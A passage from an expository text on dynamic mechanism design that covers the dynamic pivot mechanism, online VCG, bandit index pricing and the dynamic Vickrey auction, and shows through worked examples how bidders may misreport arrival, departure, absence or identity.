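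Suppose agent $i$ has type $\theta_i$ but reports something else, and the operator responds with decision $\hat k$. From the next period on the agent will be honest and can expect its marginal contribution, so its total expected payoff is

$$v_i(\hat k,\theta_i) - \hat p_i + \delta\, \mathbb{E}\big[ V^*(\theta') - V^*(\theta'_{-i}) \mid \hat k \big],$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the payment that results from the false report. Inserting the payment formula for $\hat p_i$ makes the terms in $V^*(\theta'_{-i})$ cancel, which leaves

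$$\Big[ \sum_j v_j(\hat k,\theta_j) + \delta\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(\theta') \mid \hat k\big] \Big] - V^*(\theta_{-i}).$$

The agent cannot affect the last term. The bracket is the expected total value to everyone, at true types, if the operator chooses $\hat k$ now and follows the efficient policy afterwards. The decision $k^*$ maximizes this value, and the operator chooses it if the agent is honest.

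In the scheduling example, the owner of the job worth 6 could report 11 and go first. The owner would then pay a tenth of 10 + 0.9 × 2, or 1.18, and gain 4.82 instead of the 5.22 from reporting truthfully. This loss of 0.40 equals the drop in the schedule's total value, from 17.02 to 16.62.

The proof works for any current types of the other agents, as periodic ex post incentive compatibility requires. It also holds if the agent has lied in the past, because the payment depends only on current reports. But honesty is not a dominant strategy in general, as Bergemann and Välimäki note in their survey.

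### Paying while nobody gets the object

The word "periodic" in periodic ex post incentive compatibility signals that an agent may later wish it had lied. In Bergemann and Välimäki's example from the first section, bidder 1 values an object at 0.7. Bidder 2 will learn next period whether its own value is 1 or 0, which are equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, the efficient policy is to wait.

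Both bidders pay for the delay. Without bidder 1, the operator could give the object to bidder 2 at once, for an expected value of 0.5, but waiting reduces this to 0.45. Bidder 1 therefore pays 0.05. Without bidder 2, bidder 1 could get 0.7 from the object now instead of 0.63 later, so bidder 2 pays 0.07. After good news, bidder 2 gets the object and pays another 0.7. After bad news, the object is worth nothing to bidder 2, so bidder 1 gets it without a further payment.

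Both bidders gain on average. Bidder 2, for example, expects a net gain of −0.07 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.065. But if the news is bad, it has paid 0.07 and received nothing. If it had reported at the start that the object was certainly worthless to it, the operator would have given the object to bidder 1 immediately and charged bidder 2 nothing.

Bergemann and Välimäki prove that in every period, whatever has happened so far, an honest agent expects to do at least as well by staying as by leaving for good. They call this an ex post participation constraint, but it covers only future payoffs, so an agent may still regret having joined.

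### Bidders who learn by using the resource

In their main application, Bergemann and Välimäki consider an operator who leases a single object, such as a licence, to one bidder at a time. Bidders do not know exactly what the object is worth to them, and only the current holder learns more. The operator must therefore weigh the value of using the object now against the value of what a bidder might learn from holding it.

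This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must choose between slot machines with unknown odds. It has a well-known solution, the index policy. The operator calculates an index for each bidder and gives the object to the bidder with the highest one:

$$\gamma_i = \max_{\tau} \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{l=0}^{\tau} \delta^l v_{i,l}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{l=0}^{\tau} \delta^l\big]}.$$

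Here $v_{i,l}$ is bidder $i$'s value after it has held the object for $l$ periods, and $\tau$ is a rule for when to take the object away, based on what the bidder has learned so far. The index is the highest discounted average value per period that the operator can get from this bidder by choosing when to stop. It depends only on what is known about that bidder, and it does not change while someone else has the object. The operator can therefore compare bidders using one number for each, without planning for every combination of what they might learn.

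Suppose bidder X values the object at 7 in every period. Bidder Y values it at either 10 or 0, with equal probability, and finds out which by using it once. The best rule for Y is to try the object once, keep it if the value is 10, and give it up if the value is 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, holding the object forever counts as 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 periods. The expected value under this rule is 0.5 × 100 = 50, and the expected number of discounted periods is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, so Y's index is 50 / 5.5, or about 9.1. X's index is 7. Y therefore gets the object first, although its expected value for the current period is only 5.

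The price is easy to find. While the winner has the object, the others learn nothing, so the best plan for them remains the same and only starts one period later. If that plan is worth $V^*(\theta_{-i})$ today, it is worth $\delta V^*(\theta_{-i})$ after the delay, and the winner pays the difference:

$$p_i = (1-\delta)\, V^*(\theta_{-i}).$$

The losing bidders pay nothing, because the same bidder would have won without them.

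Without Y, X would keep the object forever, which is worth 70. In the first period, Y therefore pays 0.1 × 70 = 7 for an expected value of 5. It accepts this loss for the chance of good news, after which it gains 3 in every period. The price depends only on information about the others, so it stays at 7 as long as Y has the object, whatever Y learns.

With only two bidders, the winner always pays its rival's current expected value, as in an ordinary second-price auction. With more bidders it can pay more. Add bidder Z, who values the object at 9.5 in every period and so has the highest index. The best plan without Z is to let Y try the object, then leave it with Y after good news or give it to X after bad news. This plan is worth

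$$5 + 0.9 \times (0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 70) = 81.5,$$

so Z pays 8.15 per period. That is more than the current expected value of either rival, which is 7 for X and 5 for Y. If X were Z's only rival, Z would pay 7, and if Y were the only one, it would pay 5. Having both available is worth more to the operator than having either alone, because it can fall back on X if Y turns out to have no use for the object. By holding the object, Z postpones the benefit of that choice too.

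### Why the operator cannot change when agents pay

An agent with the common discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent between paying 1 now and paying 1/0.9 next period. Many payment schedules therefore seem to give the same incentives, but Bergemann and Välimäki show that only one of them satisfies two further conditions.

The first condition, efficient exit, requires that agents neither pay nor receive anything once they can no longer affect any decision. The delayed VCG mechanism violates this condition because it may bill café customers long after they have left. Bergemann and Välimäki give practical reasons for the condition. Late payments require a commitment to pay them, and keeping accounts open costs money.

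The second condition, diverse preferences, requires each agent's set of possible types to include two simple kinds. The first is a type that values nothing, now or later. The second is, for any decision and any amount $x \geq 0$, a type that values that decision at $x$ in the current period only, and everything else at zero. These types need only be possible, even if the operator thinks them unlikely.

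The theorem states that under diverse preferences, the dynamic pivot mechanism is the only efficient mechanism that satisfies periodic ex post incentive compatibility, participation in every period and efficient exit.

The timing of payments affects whether users report truthfully. The user with a job worth 5 in every period pays 0.4 each time for delaying a rival's job worth 4. Suppose the operator instead collects only 0.1 in the first period and adds the missing 0.3, with interest, to the next bill. Another user needs the machine only today and values it at 0.3. The efficient policy would turn this user away, since serving it would cost the rival 0.4. But the user can claim to have a job worth 5 in every period, pay 0.1, and report tomorrow that it needs nothing more. Efficient exit then prevents the operator from collecting the rest, so the user gains 0.2 by lying.

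The operator could instead collect early, taking a deposit of 4 from the long-term user and returning it when the user leaves. The interest lost on the deposit is exactly 0.4 per period, so the user would have the same incentives as before. But the refund would go to an agent who no longer affects any decision, which violates efficient exit. Without the refund, the user has paid for everything up front. If its need later falls to 0.1 per period, it will still claim the machine, because it owes nothing more for keeping it and gets no money back for leaving.

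These lies require the agent to report later that its needs have changed. If types are static and each agent reports only once, the operator has more freedom over when to collect payments, so both the delayed and the online VCG mechanism can make honesty optimal.

### What honesty alone determines

If the operator gives up participation and efficient exit, it can choose from a larger family of payment rules, the dynamic Groves mechanisms. Yoon (2020), in *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains*, writes the total that an agent can expect to pay, from the current period on, as

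$$Z_i(\theta) = \Phi_i(\theta_{-i}) - G_i(\theta),$$

where $G_i(\theta)$ is the total value that the others can expect under the efficient policy, and $\Phi_i$ is any charge that does not depend on agent $i$'s type. Subtracting $G_i$ makes the agent care about everyone's value, and adding $\Phi_i$ leaves its incentives unchanged.

The dynamic pivot mechanism sets $\Phi_i(\theta_{-i}) = V^*(\theta_{-i})$. Setting $\Phi_i$ to zero instead gives what the economists Susan Athey and Ilya Segal call the team mechanism, in which each agent's payoff is the total value. For the three jobs worth 10, 6 and 2, each owner would end up with 17.02, and the operator would pay out 34.04 in all, twice what the jobs are worth.

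In his 2021 introduction, Yoon shows that if any type is possible, an efficient mechanism is periodic ex post incentive compatible if and only if it belongs to this family. He credits the computer scientist Ruggiero Cavallo with essentially the same result in 2008. The earlier paper extends it to many cases where the possible types are limited, such as a buyer whose value lies between 0 and 1 and partly carries over from one period to the next.

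Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design: A Myersonian Approach*, prove a related result for any allocation rule, efficient or not. Consider two agents whose starting types differ slightly. The agent with the higher type could imitate the other, receiving the same allocation at the same price, so honesty must leave it at least as well off as that. The reverse comparison limits how much better off it can be. Together, these comparisons determine how fast an honest agent's expected payoff $U$ rises with its starting type:

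$$\frac{dU}{d\theta_0} = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \delta^t I_t\, \frac{\partial v(k_t,\theta_t)}{\partial \theta_t} \Big].$$

The impulse response $I_t$ is the amount by which a small change in the starting type changes the type $t$ periods later. In a simple case from *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a review of the field, each period's type is a fraction $\kappa$ of the previous type plus random noise, so $I_t = \kappa^t$. For a customer who uses a service in every period and values each use at $\theta_t$, with $\delta = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, raising the starting type by 1 raises the expected payoff by 1 / (1 − 0.45), or about 1.8. If the type never changed, the increase would be 10.

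Because the formula contains no payments, any two mechanisms that induce honest reporting and use the same allocation rule give an agent the same expected payoff for every starting type, up to a constant. Pavan, Segal and Toikka show that with a single agent, the discounted sum of payments is also the same, up to a constant, for almost every sequence of types. With several agents, this holds on average over the others' types, provided that an agent can never learn anything about their types from its own.

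Pavan, Segal and Toikka's theorem covers a seller who maximises revenue as well as an operator who maximises total value, and it does not require efficient exit. It requires each agent's type to be a single, continuously varying number in each period, whereas Bergemann and Välimäki allow more complicated types. The two results also restrict payments differently. A charge of 0.4 per period and a refundable deposit of 4 have the same discounted sum however long the user stays, so the theorem does not distinguish between them. Bergemann and Välimäki's efficient exit condition rules out the deposit.

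## Who bears the risk of future demand

Under both the online VCG mechanism and the dynamic pivot mechanism, an honest agent can expect to gain its marginal contribution. With online VCG, the operator calculates that amount when the agent arrives and guarantees it, so the operator bears the risk of unexpectedly high or low demand. With the dynamic pivot mechanism, the agent bears that risk, because it pays each period for the loss it imposes on the others, and its gain therefore depends on who arrives later.

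### Equal gains at arrival

Cavallo, Parkes and Singh (2009), in *Efficient Mechanisms with Dynamic Populations and Dynamic Types*, showed that an agent with a static type has the same expected payoff under the two mechanisms when it arrives, while later demand is still unknown. The result requires the independent-arrivals condition, under which past arrivals do not help predict who will come next, given the operator's past decisions.

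The equivalence follows from the payment formulas. Suppose that agent $i$ reports a type on arrival and the operator holds it to that report. In the $t$-th period after its arrival, the pivot rule charges the agent its reported value $\hat v_{i,t}$ minus its flow marginal contribution. On average, the discounted flow contributions add up to the marginal contribution at arrival, so the expected total payment is

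$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \delta^t p_{i,t}\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \delta^t \hat v_{i,t}\Big] - \big[V^*(h) - V^*(h_{-i})\big].$$

The right side of the equation is also the expected payment under online VCG. The equation holds for both false and honest reports, so a lie on arrival changes the agent's expected payoff by the same amount under either rule. The operator makes the same decisions and collects the same average revenue under both rules.

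An agent with a static type reports only once, and when it chooses that report, only the expected total of its later payments matters. The operator can therefore charge more if demand turns out high and less if it turns out low, or the reverse, as long as this doesn't change the expected total for any possible report. The operator has less freedom when types are dynamic, because the agent reports again after learning more.

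### Three agents and one item

Suppose three agents want a single item, which the operator can allocate today or tomorrow. A patient agent is present on both days and values the item at 0.7. An impatient agent values it at 0.6 and leaves tonight. A rival will arrive tomorrow, and its value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Nobody discounts the future.

If the operator waits, it can give the item to whichever of the patient agent and the rival values it more. If the patient agent reports a value $x$, waiting is worth

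$$\mathbb{E}[\max(x,U)] = x \cdot x + \int_x^1 u\,du = \frac{1+x^2}{2},$$

where $U$ is the rival's value. For $x = 0.7$ this is 0.745, which is more than the 0.7 or 0.6 available today, so the operator waits. Without the patient agent, it would give the item to the impatient agent for 0.6, because the rival is worth only 0.5 on average. The patient agent's marginal contribution is 0.745 − 0.6 = 0.145.

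Under online VCG, the patient agent gains 0.145 whatever happens. If it gets the item, it pays 0.7 − 0.145 = 0.555. If the rival gets the item, the operator pays the patient agent 0.145.

Under the pivot rule, the patient agent pays 0.1 today, because its presence makes the operator hold an item that the others could have used for 0.6 today and can use for only 0.5 on average tomorrow. If it wins tomorrow, it also pays the rival's value. It therefore loses 0.1 if the rival outbids it, which happens with probability 0.3. If the rival's value is between 0.6 and 0.7, the patient agent gets the item and still ends up with a loss. At 0.65, for example, it has paid 0.75 in total for something worth 0.7. Against a weak rival it can gain as much as 0.6, and the average is

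$$-0.1 + \int_0^{0.7} (0.7-u)\,du = -0.1 + 0.245 = 0.145.$$

The two rules are also equivalent when an agent misreports. If the patient agent reported 0.9, it would win more often but sometimes pay more than the item is worth to it, and its expected gain would fall to 0.125 under both rules.

Agents in these models care only about their average gain, so they are indifferent between the two rules, but a loss-averse agent may not be. Under the pivot rule, the patient agent's possible gains contribute 0.18 to its average and its possible losses subtract 0.035. If it weighted losses six times as heavily as gains, it would value the prospect at 0.18 − 0.21 = −0.03. It would then do better to report a value of zero, let the impatient agent have the item and pay nothing. Online VCG avoids this problem if the agent accepts the operator's forecast. An honest report then brings it a certain 0.145,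 and no lie has a higher average, so risk aversion only strengthens its reason to be honest.

### When the operator has to pay

In the three-agent example, the operator can afford the guarantee. If the rival wins, the rival pays 0.7, of which 0.145 goes to the patient agent and the operator keeps 0.555. If the patient agent wins, the operator also collects 0.555. The operator's revenue under online VCG is therefore as certain as the patient agent's gain, and only the rival's gain varies.

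The operator does worse when later arrivals displace someone without paying for it. Suppose the operator has two units, and a patient buyer wants both or nothing and values the pair at $100. There is a 1% chance that two more buyers will arrive tomorrow, each wanting one unit and valuing it at $150. The operator waits because the patient buyer loses nothing by waiting.

The patient buyer's marginal contribution is 0.99 × $100 = $99, because the buyer adds $100 of value if nobody else comes and nothing if the two rare buyers come. Under online VCG, the patient buyer gets both units and pays $1 if nobody else comes. If the rare buyers come, each gets one unit, and the operator owes the patient buyer $99.

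The rare buyers pay nothing towards this because neither one alone imposes a cost on anyone. If either had stayed away, the other would still have taken a unit for $150, and the patient buyer would still have gone without. Together, however, they cost the patient buyer $100. A static VCG auction has the same weakness, but its operator merely collects no revenue. Here the operator has also promised to compensate the patient buyer, so it runs a deficit of $99.

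Under the pivot rule, nobody pays anything in either case. The patient buyer isn't charged for the delay because the others would have wanted the operator to wait too. The buyer gains $100 with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise, so its average gain is again $99. The operator's average revenue is zero under both rules, but under online VCG it earns $1 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses $99 in the remaining case.

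The online operator in effect sells insurance. An operator that runs thousands of allocations can treat the occasional $99 as a cost of business and may be better able to carry the risk than its customers. A small operator with no reserves may be unable to keep its promise, in which case agents have no reason to believe the promise when they report. The pivot rule suits a small operator better, but customers have to accept that they may pay and get nothing.

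Both guarantees hold only under certain conditions. An honest agent can lose under online VCG if its arrival lowers the total value, as with the second robot in the corridor. In Yoon's example of a seller and a buyer, the operator runs a deficit under the pivot rule even on average. With static types, the equivalence theorem implies that online VCG would have the same average deficit.

### Charging the lowest value that would have won

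*The Dynamic Vickrey Auction* (Mierendorff, 2013) presents a mechanism for allocating a single object that never leaves a buyer with a loss or the operator with a deficit. Buyers arrive at random over a fixed number of periods, and their value for the object may depend in any way on when they get it. No buyer ever receives money. Only the buyer who gets the object pays, and it pays once, at a price the operator can calculate without waiting for later arrivals.

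The price is the lowest value with which the winner could still have won the object in that period. In a one-shot auction this is the second-highest bid, as in Vickrey's original rule. In the three-agent example, the patient agent has to clear two hurdles. It must be worth waiting for, which requires

$$\frac{1+x^2}{2} \ge 0.6, \quad\text{or}\quad x \ge \sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.447,$$

and tomorrow it must beat the rival. If it wins, it therefore pays 0.447 or the rival's value, whichever is larger. If it loses, it pays nothing.

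| | Rival worth 0.3 | Rival worth 0.65 | Rival worth 0.9 | Average over all rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient agent's net gain: online VCG | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| Patient agent's net gain: pivot rule | 0.300 | −0.050 | −0.100 | 0.145 |
| Patient agent's net gain: dynamic Vickrey auction | 0.253 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.145 |
| Operator's revenue: online VCG | 0.555 | 0.555 | 0.555 | 0.555 |
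| Operator's revenue: pivot rule | 0.400 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.555 |
| Operator's revenue: dynamic Vickrey auction | 0.447 | 0.650 | 0.700 | 0.555 |

The averages match because the price floor of 0.447 replaces the pivot rule's charge for waiting. The floor raises the patient agent's payment only when the rival is worth less than 0.447. Averaged over all possible rivals, the increase is 0.447² / 2 = 0.1, the same amount the pivot rule collects in advance. But the dynamic Vickrey auction collects it only when the patient agent wins and the rival's value is low enough to leave the agent with a gain.

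A theorem from Mierendorff (2011), in *Optimal Dynamic Mechanism Design with Deadlines*, confirms the 0.145. It applies to buyers who don't discount the future and get the object, if at all, in the last period in which they can use it. Under any mechanism that makes honesty optimal for such buyers, a buyer's expected gain is the gain of a buyer with value zero plus the probability of winning, added up over all values from zero to its own. A patient agent with a value below 0.447 never wins in the example, and one with a higher value $s$ wins with probability $s$. The expected gain is therefore

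$$\int_{0.447}^{0.7} s\,ds = \frac{0.49-0.20}{2} = 0.145.$$

The new price also makes the patient agent less dependent on the forecast. Its reported value affects only whether it wins, so as long as it reports that it is patient, it should report its true value whatever it believes about the rival. Under online VCG, an agent who is certain it will face a strong rival would exaggerate its value to raise its compensation.

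An agent's incentive to report its patience honestly still depends on the forecast. If the patient agent claims that it too must leave tonight, it gets the item at once for 0.6, the impatient agent's value, and gains 0.1 for certain. That is less than the 0.145 it can expect from honesty, but an agent who knows that the rival's value is above 0.6 would do better by lying. Mierendorff notes that, on average, buyers have no reason to hide a later deadline when the operator maximises total value. They may have one when the seller maximises revenue.

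### Why the rule needs a single object

If a buyer's value can change with the date, its type is a list of values, one for each period, and "the lowest value that would have won" could be defined in many ways. Mierendorff (2010), in *Essays on Dynamic Mechanism Design*, shows that with one object the list reduces to essentially a single number. Under the efficient policy, each buyer has only one period in which it might win, and only its value for that period affects its price.

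If a buyer would get the object today if there were no other buyers, the operator will hold it back only if another buyer makes waiting worthwhile. That other buyer must offer more later than the first one does, so the first buyer won't get it later either.

Suppose a buyer values an object at 0.9 today and 0.7 tomorrow, and the only competition is a rival who arrives tomorrow, again with a value between 0 and 1. Waiting is worth 0.745, so the buyer gets the object today. The buyer pays 0.5, the value of keeping the object for the rival. This price ignores what the object would be worth to the buyer tomorrow. If the operator instead charged 0.745, the lowest value for today at which it would not wait, the buyer would gain only 0.155. The buyer would then do better to hide its interest in today's allocation and compete tomorrow, for an expected gain of 0.245.

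This no longer works if an agent could win in more than one period. Suppose that on Monday the operator can lease a machine for both Tuesday and Wednesday to a long job worth 15, which cannot wait. A user needs the machine for one day and values it at 10 on Tuesday or 6 on Wednesday. With probability 0.5, a second user will arrive on Tuesday who needs the machine that day and values it at 20.

Turning the long job away gives an expected value of 0.5 × (20 + 6) + 0.5 × 10 = 18, so the operator turns it away. The first user then gets Wednesday if the second user arrives and Tuesday otherwise. Under Mierendorff's rule, the price of each day would be the lowest value at which a user who could use only that day would make the operator turn the long job away, which is 10 for Tuesday and 5 for Wednesday. The first user would therefore gain nothing from Tuesday and 1 from Wednesday, for an expected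 gain of 0.5 if it reported honestly. But if it claimed to have no use for Tuesday, the operator would still turn the long job away, and the user would get Wednesday for 5 and gain 1 for certain.

The operator turned the long job away because of the user's values for both days, but the price for each day ignores the value for the other, so it is too high. Online VCG counts both values. The user's marginal contribution is 18 − 15 = 3, so it would pay 7 for Tuesday or 3 for Wednesday and gain 3 either way. If it denied having a use for Tuesday, its marginal contribution and gain would both fall to 16 − 15 = 1.

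## Lies about arrival, departure and absence

An agent can lie about time by reporting late, misstating how long it will wait, pretending to be out of contact, or coming back under another name.

### Reporting late to force a wait

The example again has a single machine hour, a job worth 6 and a large job worth 10 that will arrive tomorrow with probability 0.5. This time the job worth 6 can run on either day, but the operator's rules require it to accept or reject each request on the day the request arrives. So the operator still accepts the job today, and under online VCG the job's owner pays 5 and gains 1.

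Now suppose the owner waits until tomorrow to report the job. The operator has no request today, so it still has the hour tomorrow. If the large job arrives, it gets the hour, and the owner of the smaller job gets nothing and pays nothing. If the large job doesn't arrive, the owner gets the hour for free and gains 6. The average gain from reporting late is therefore 3.

The late report also raises the expected total value from 6 to 8, because the operator finds out whether the large job is coming before it commits the hour. The owner receives the whole gain of 2, since VCG payments give each agent whatever it adds to the total. Parkes and Singh prove more generally that honest reporting cannot be a Bayes-Nash equilibrium under the delayed rule if agents have any patience and the rules forbid the operator from postponing a decision when doing so would improve its policy. They note that the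 online rule also depends on the freedom to postpone, which they call stalling.

If the operator may postpone its answer, it waits instead of the owner. When the owner reports promptly, the expected total is 8, the owner's marginal contribution is 8 − 5 = 3, and the owner no longer gains by hiding.

Quick answers can still be efficient. Suppose the owner would lose 3 by not knowing until tomorrow whether the job will run. Waiting is then worth only 8 − 3 = 5, so the efficient policy accepts the job at once. An owner who reported late would also lose 3, and would gain zero on average instead of 1.

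Buyers can also gain by reporting late if the price is badly designed. Parkes considers a seller with one item, six buyers and no forecast. The seller sets the price at the higher of the first two bids, then sells to the next buyer who bids more. Buyer 1 arrives in period 1, stays until period 7 and values the item at 6. Buyers with values of 2 and 4 arrive in periods 3 and 4, and one with a value of 8 arrives in period 6. If everyone is honest, the first two bids are 6 and 2, so the buyer with a value of 8 gets the item for 6 and buyer 1 gets nothing. If buyer 1 instead waits until period 5 to bid, the first two bids are 2 and 4, and buyer 1 gets the item for 4, a gain of 2.

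The seller can fix this by letting early bidders win. After the second bid, the seller first offers the item to the highest bidder so far, if that bidder is still present, at the second-highest bid. Buyer 1 then gets the item in period 3 at a price of 2 and has no reason to wait.

### Misstating how long one can wait

Return to the job worth 6, with an operator that is free to postpone its decision. The owner might understate the job's patience to get the hour immediately, or overstate it to earn a larger marginal contribution. Neither lie pays under online VCG if the forecast is correct:

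| When the job can really run | What the owner reports | Owner's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Either day | Either day | 3 |
| Either day | Today only | 1 |
| Today only | Today only | 1 |
| Today only | Either day | 0 |

In the last case, the operator waits and credits the owner with a marginal contribution of 3. If the large job arrives, the operator pays the owner 3. Otherwise it runs the smaller job tomorrow, when the result is worthless, and the owner pays 6 − 3 = 3. These payments cancel on average. But an owner who thinks the large job has more than a two-thirds chance of arriving would expect to gain more than 1 from this lie. Parkes proves that agents have no reason to misstate their departure in either direction, but only in the Bayes-Nash sense.

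Lies about departure cause more trouble in auctions that use no forecast and aim to make honesty a dominant strategy. In the truthful version of Jane's ice-cream auction, each winner pays the lowest bid that would have won it a cone at some point during its stay. Suppose buyer 1 values a cone at 100 and has to leave after the first hour. To win in that hour, it must beat buyer 2, who bids 80, so it pays 80. If buyer 1 claims to be staying for both hours, it still gets its cone in the first hour but pays only 60, because a bid just above 60 would have won in the second.

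The auction is therefore truthful only if buyers cannot claim to stay longer than they will. Parkes suggests several settings where this assumption is reasonable. A tour group may leave at a commonly known time, and a café can require its WiFi customers to stay as long as they said they would. An operator of shared computers can run a job early but hold back the result until the owner's reported departure.

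Holding back the result works because an agent that falsely claims to be patient then receives it too late to benefit. Parkes shows that the mechanism need not always wait until the agent's reported departure, only until the earliest departure the agent could have reported without raising its price. Buyer 1 could have had the price of 60 only by staying for the second hour, so it must get its cone in that hour. When goods expire, this restriction means that no deterministic truthful auction of this kind can guarantee a fixed share of the highest possible total value unless late-departure claims are banned.

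When agents cannot exaggerate their patience, the operator can pay patient agents to report truthfully. In another of Parkes's examples, an agent with a value of $10 gets the item for $8 if it is impatient and gets nothing if it is patient. A patient agent could gain $2 by pretending to be impatient, so the operator pays it $100 for reporting that it is patient, though any payment of at least $2 would be enough. An impatient agent would also want the $100, but to get it, the agent would have to claim a later departure than its true one, which it cannot do.

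### Where the revelation principle fails

Economists usually consider only mechanisms in which each agent reports its type and does best by reporting it honestly. The revelation principle justifies this restriction. Whatever messages a mechanism uses, the operator could instead ask agents for their types and then send the messages each agent would have chosen. An agent that could gain by misreporting its type could also have gained by sending different messages in the original mechanism.

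The last step fails when agents cannot send messages after they leave. An operator acting for an agent can send a message after the agent itself would have left. Parkes, who credits the observation to Mallesh Pai and Rakesh Vohra, illustrates this with one agent, one item and two periods. The agent values the item at 1 and is present either in the first period only or in both.

The operator offers the item for 3 in the first period and refunds 2.01 to a buyer who sends a message in the second. A patient agent buys the item, collects the refund, and gains 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. An impatient agent doesn't buy, because it would leave before it could claim the refund and would lose 2.

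In a direct mechanism with the same result, the agent states its departure once, on arrival. Any agent that reports being patient gets the item immediately and pays 0.99 in total. An impatient agent can make the same report and gain 0.01. No direct mechanism can reproduce the original outcome while giving every agent a reason to report truthfully, because the refund depended on an action that only a patient agent could take.

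The principle holds again if agents can claim neither an earlier arrival nor a later departure than their true ones. Otherwise, the operator can require each agent to send a heartbeat, a message with no content, in every period between its reported arrival and departure. The agent still reports its type only once. In the example, the operator refunds 2.01 only if it receives a heartbeat in the second period. The impatient agent cannot send one, so it no longer gains by claiming to be patient.

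A heartbeat proves only that a person or program is still sending messages. If an impatient user can leave a program running to answer for it, the operator will pay that user the refund too. In Parkes's model, departure marks both the end of an agent's interest in the resource and the end of its ability to communicate. Heartbeats are less useful when these happen at different times.

### Agents who drop out of contact

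Heartbeats can expose an agent that has left, but not one that is present and staying silent. This matters when agents with dynamic types may lose contact temporarily. An absent agent cannot report its type or make payments, but the operator's decisions may still affect it. For example, a computing job can run while its owner is travelling.

Cavallo and colleagues extend the dynamic pivot mechanism to agents that can leave and return. The operator plans for an absent agent using the probabilities of its possible types, given its last report and the decisions made since. It also records what the agent would have owed in each period and collects the total when the agent returns.

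In an example by Cavallo and colleagues, a low-value agent gains 2 by pretending to be away, but owes 8 on its return once catch-up payments apply. A simple case with the same figures illustrates the reason. A user's job is worth either 2 or 16, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. A rival values the same machine hour at 8. If the user is in contact and honestly reports 2, the rival gets the hour. If the user is away, the operator must use the job's expected value of 9, so it runs the job.

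Without catch-up payments, the user with the job worth 2 can stay silent, get the hour and pay nothing. The user gains 2, while the total value falls from 8 to 2. A user with a job worth 16 would also stay silent, to avoid paying 8 for an hour it would have received anyway. With catch-up payments, either user owes 8 on returning, which is the value the rival lost. The first user then loses 6 overall, equal to the drop in total value, and the second saves nothing by staying silent.

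If agents discount the future, the catch-up payment includes interest. With a discount factor of 0.9, a charge of 8 that the operator collects two periods late becomes 8 / 0.9², or about 9.9.

Cavallo and colleagues assume that absent agents eventually come back. Otherwise, the user with the job worth 2 could take the result and never return to pay. If the operator can withhold the result until the user pays, the user would gain nothing by hiding, because they would not pay 8 for something worth 2. Even then, the rival would already have lost the hour.

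### Entering under several names

So far, the operator has known which reports come from the same agent. On the internet, where a new e-mail address costs nothing, one agent can pose as several. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) showed in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* that an agent can gain by doing this even under the static VCG mechanism. Their example also works when the goods are machine time on two days.

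A long job needs the machine both today and tomorrow, and is worth 12. A user values an hour on each day at 7, for a total of 14. Both are present at the start, and nobody else will arrive. If the user bids under one name, they get both hours and pay 12, the value of the long job. If they bid under two names, one for each day, they pay 12 − 7 = 5 for each, because the mechanism counts the 7 bid under the other name as value to someone else. They then pay 10 in total, which saves them 2.

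No change to the payments can solve this problem without giving up efficiency. Suppose two separate users each value one hour at 7. Either would still win with a value just above 5, so a mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy cannot charge either of them more than about 5. A single user who values both hours at 7 each could pose as these two, so the mechanism cannot charge that user more than about 10. But then a user who values each hour at 5.5 can report 7 for each, get both for about 10, and gain about 1. The efficient choice is to give the machine to the long job, which is worth 12, while the two hours are worth only 11 to this user. Yokoo and colleagues conclude that no efficient auction for combinations of goods can make it a dominant strategy to bid honestly under a single name. The same is true of dynamic mechanisms that must handle such cases, because a problem in which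 everyone arrives at the start is a special case of a dynamic one.

The trick works only when agents make each other more valuable. In the example, one of the two names adds nothing to the total on its own, because the long job still gets the machine, but it adds 2 when the other name is present. Yokoo and colleagues prove that static VCG is safe from false names if newcomers always add less when more agents are already there. This condition holds for identical units when no buyer values an additional unit more than the one before.

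A user can gain more from false names if some of them can disappear before paying. Suppose the user needs only today's hour, still worth 7. Under one name it loses to the long job. If it invents a second user who wants tomorrow's hour for 7, both names win and owe 5 each. Paying the full 10 would cost more than today's hour is worth. But if the invented user never turns up or pays, the real user gets an hour worth 7 for 5. Guo and Conitzer (2012), in *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal*, study this kind of fraud in one-shot auctions. In the mechanisms they consider, an agent cannot profit from it if the names it keeps never pay less in total than the agent would have paid for the same items using only one name.

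*False-name-proofness in Online Mechanisms* (Todo, Mouri and colleagues, 2012) was the first study of false names in auctions where bidders come and go. It starts from the repaired auction for one item, in which the seller observes roughly the first 37% of bids and then offers the item to the highest bidder still present. With six bidders, the seller waits for the second bid. Bidder 1 values the item at 6 and is present from period 1 to period 3, but the second bid does not come until period 4, so bidder 1 leaves with nothing. Bidder 1 can instead submit a tiny bid under another name in period 2. The seller then has its second bid, sells the item to bidder 1 and charges only the amount of the tiny bid. Bidder 1 could also win by leaving after period 2 and returning in period 3 under a new name.

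Todo and colleagues identify exactly which allocation rules can resist bidding under several names when each agent has a single value for being served and cannot claim to arrive earlier or leave later than it does. If an agent could win by using several names, the rule must also let it win under one name, provided its stay covers all of theirs and its value is at least the sum of the winning names' bids. With such a rule, charging each winner the lowest value that would have won makes honest bidding under one name a dominant strategy. The truthful ice-cream auction meets this condition because an extra name can only add a competitor and never brings a sale forward.

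The single-item auction fails because bidders can change the sale date by using false names. Todo and colleagues therefore fix the date in advance. If the seller in their example always waits until period 3, bidder 1 gets the item for free by bidding honestly, and a second name would only raise the price. However, bidders who know the date and must leave before it have no reason to take part, so Todo and colleagues suggest keeping the date secret or drawing it at random.

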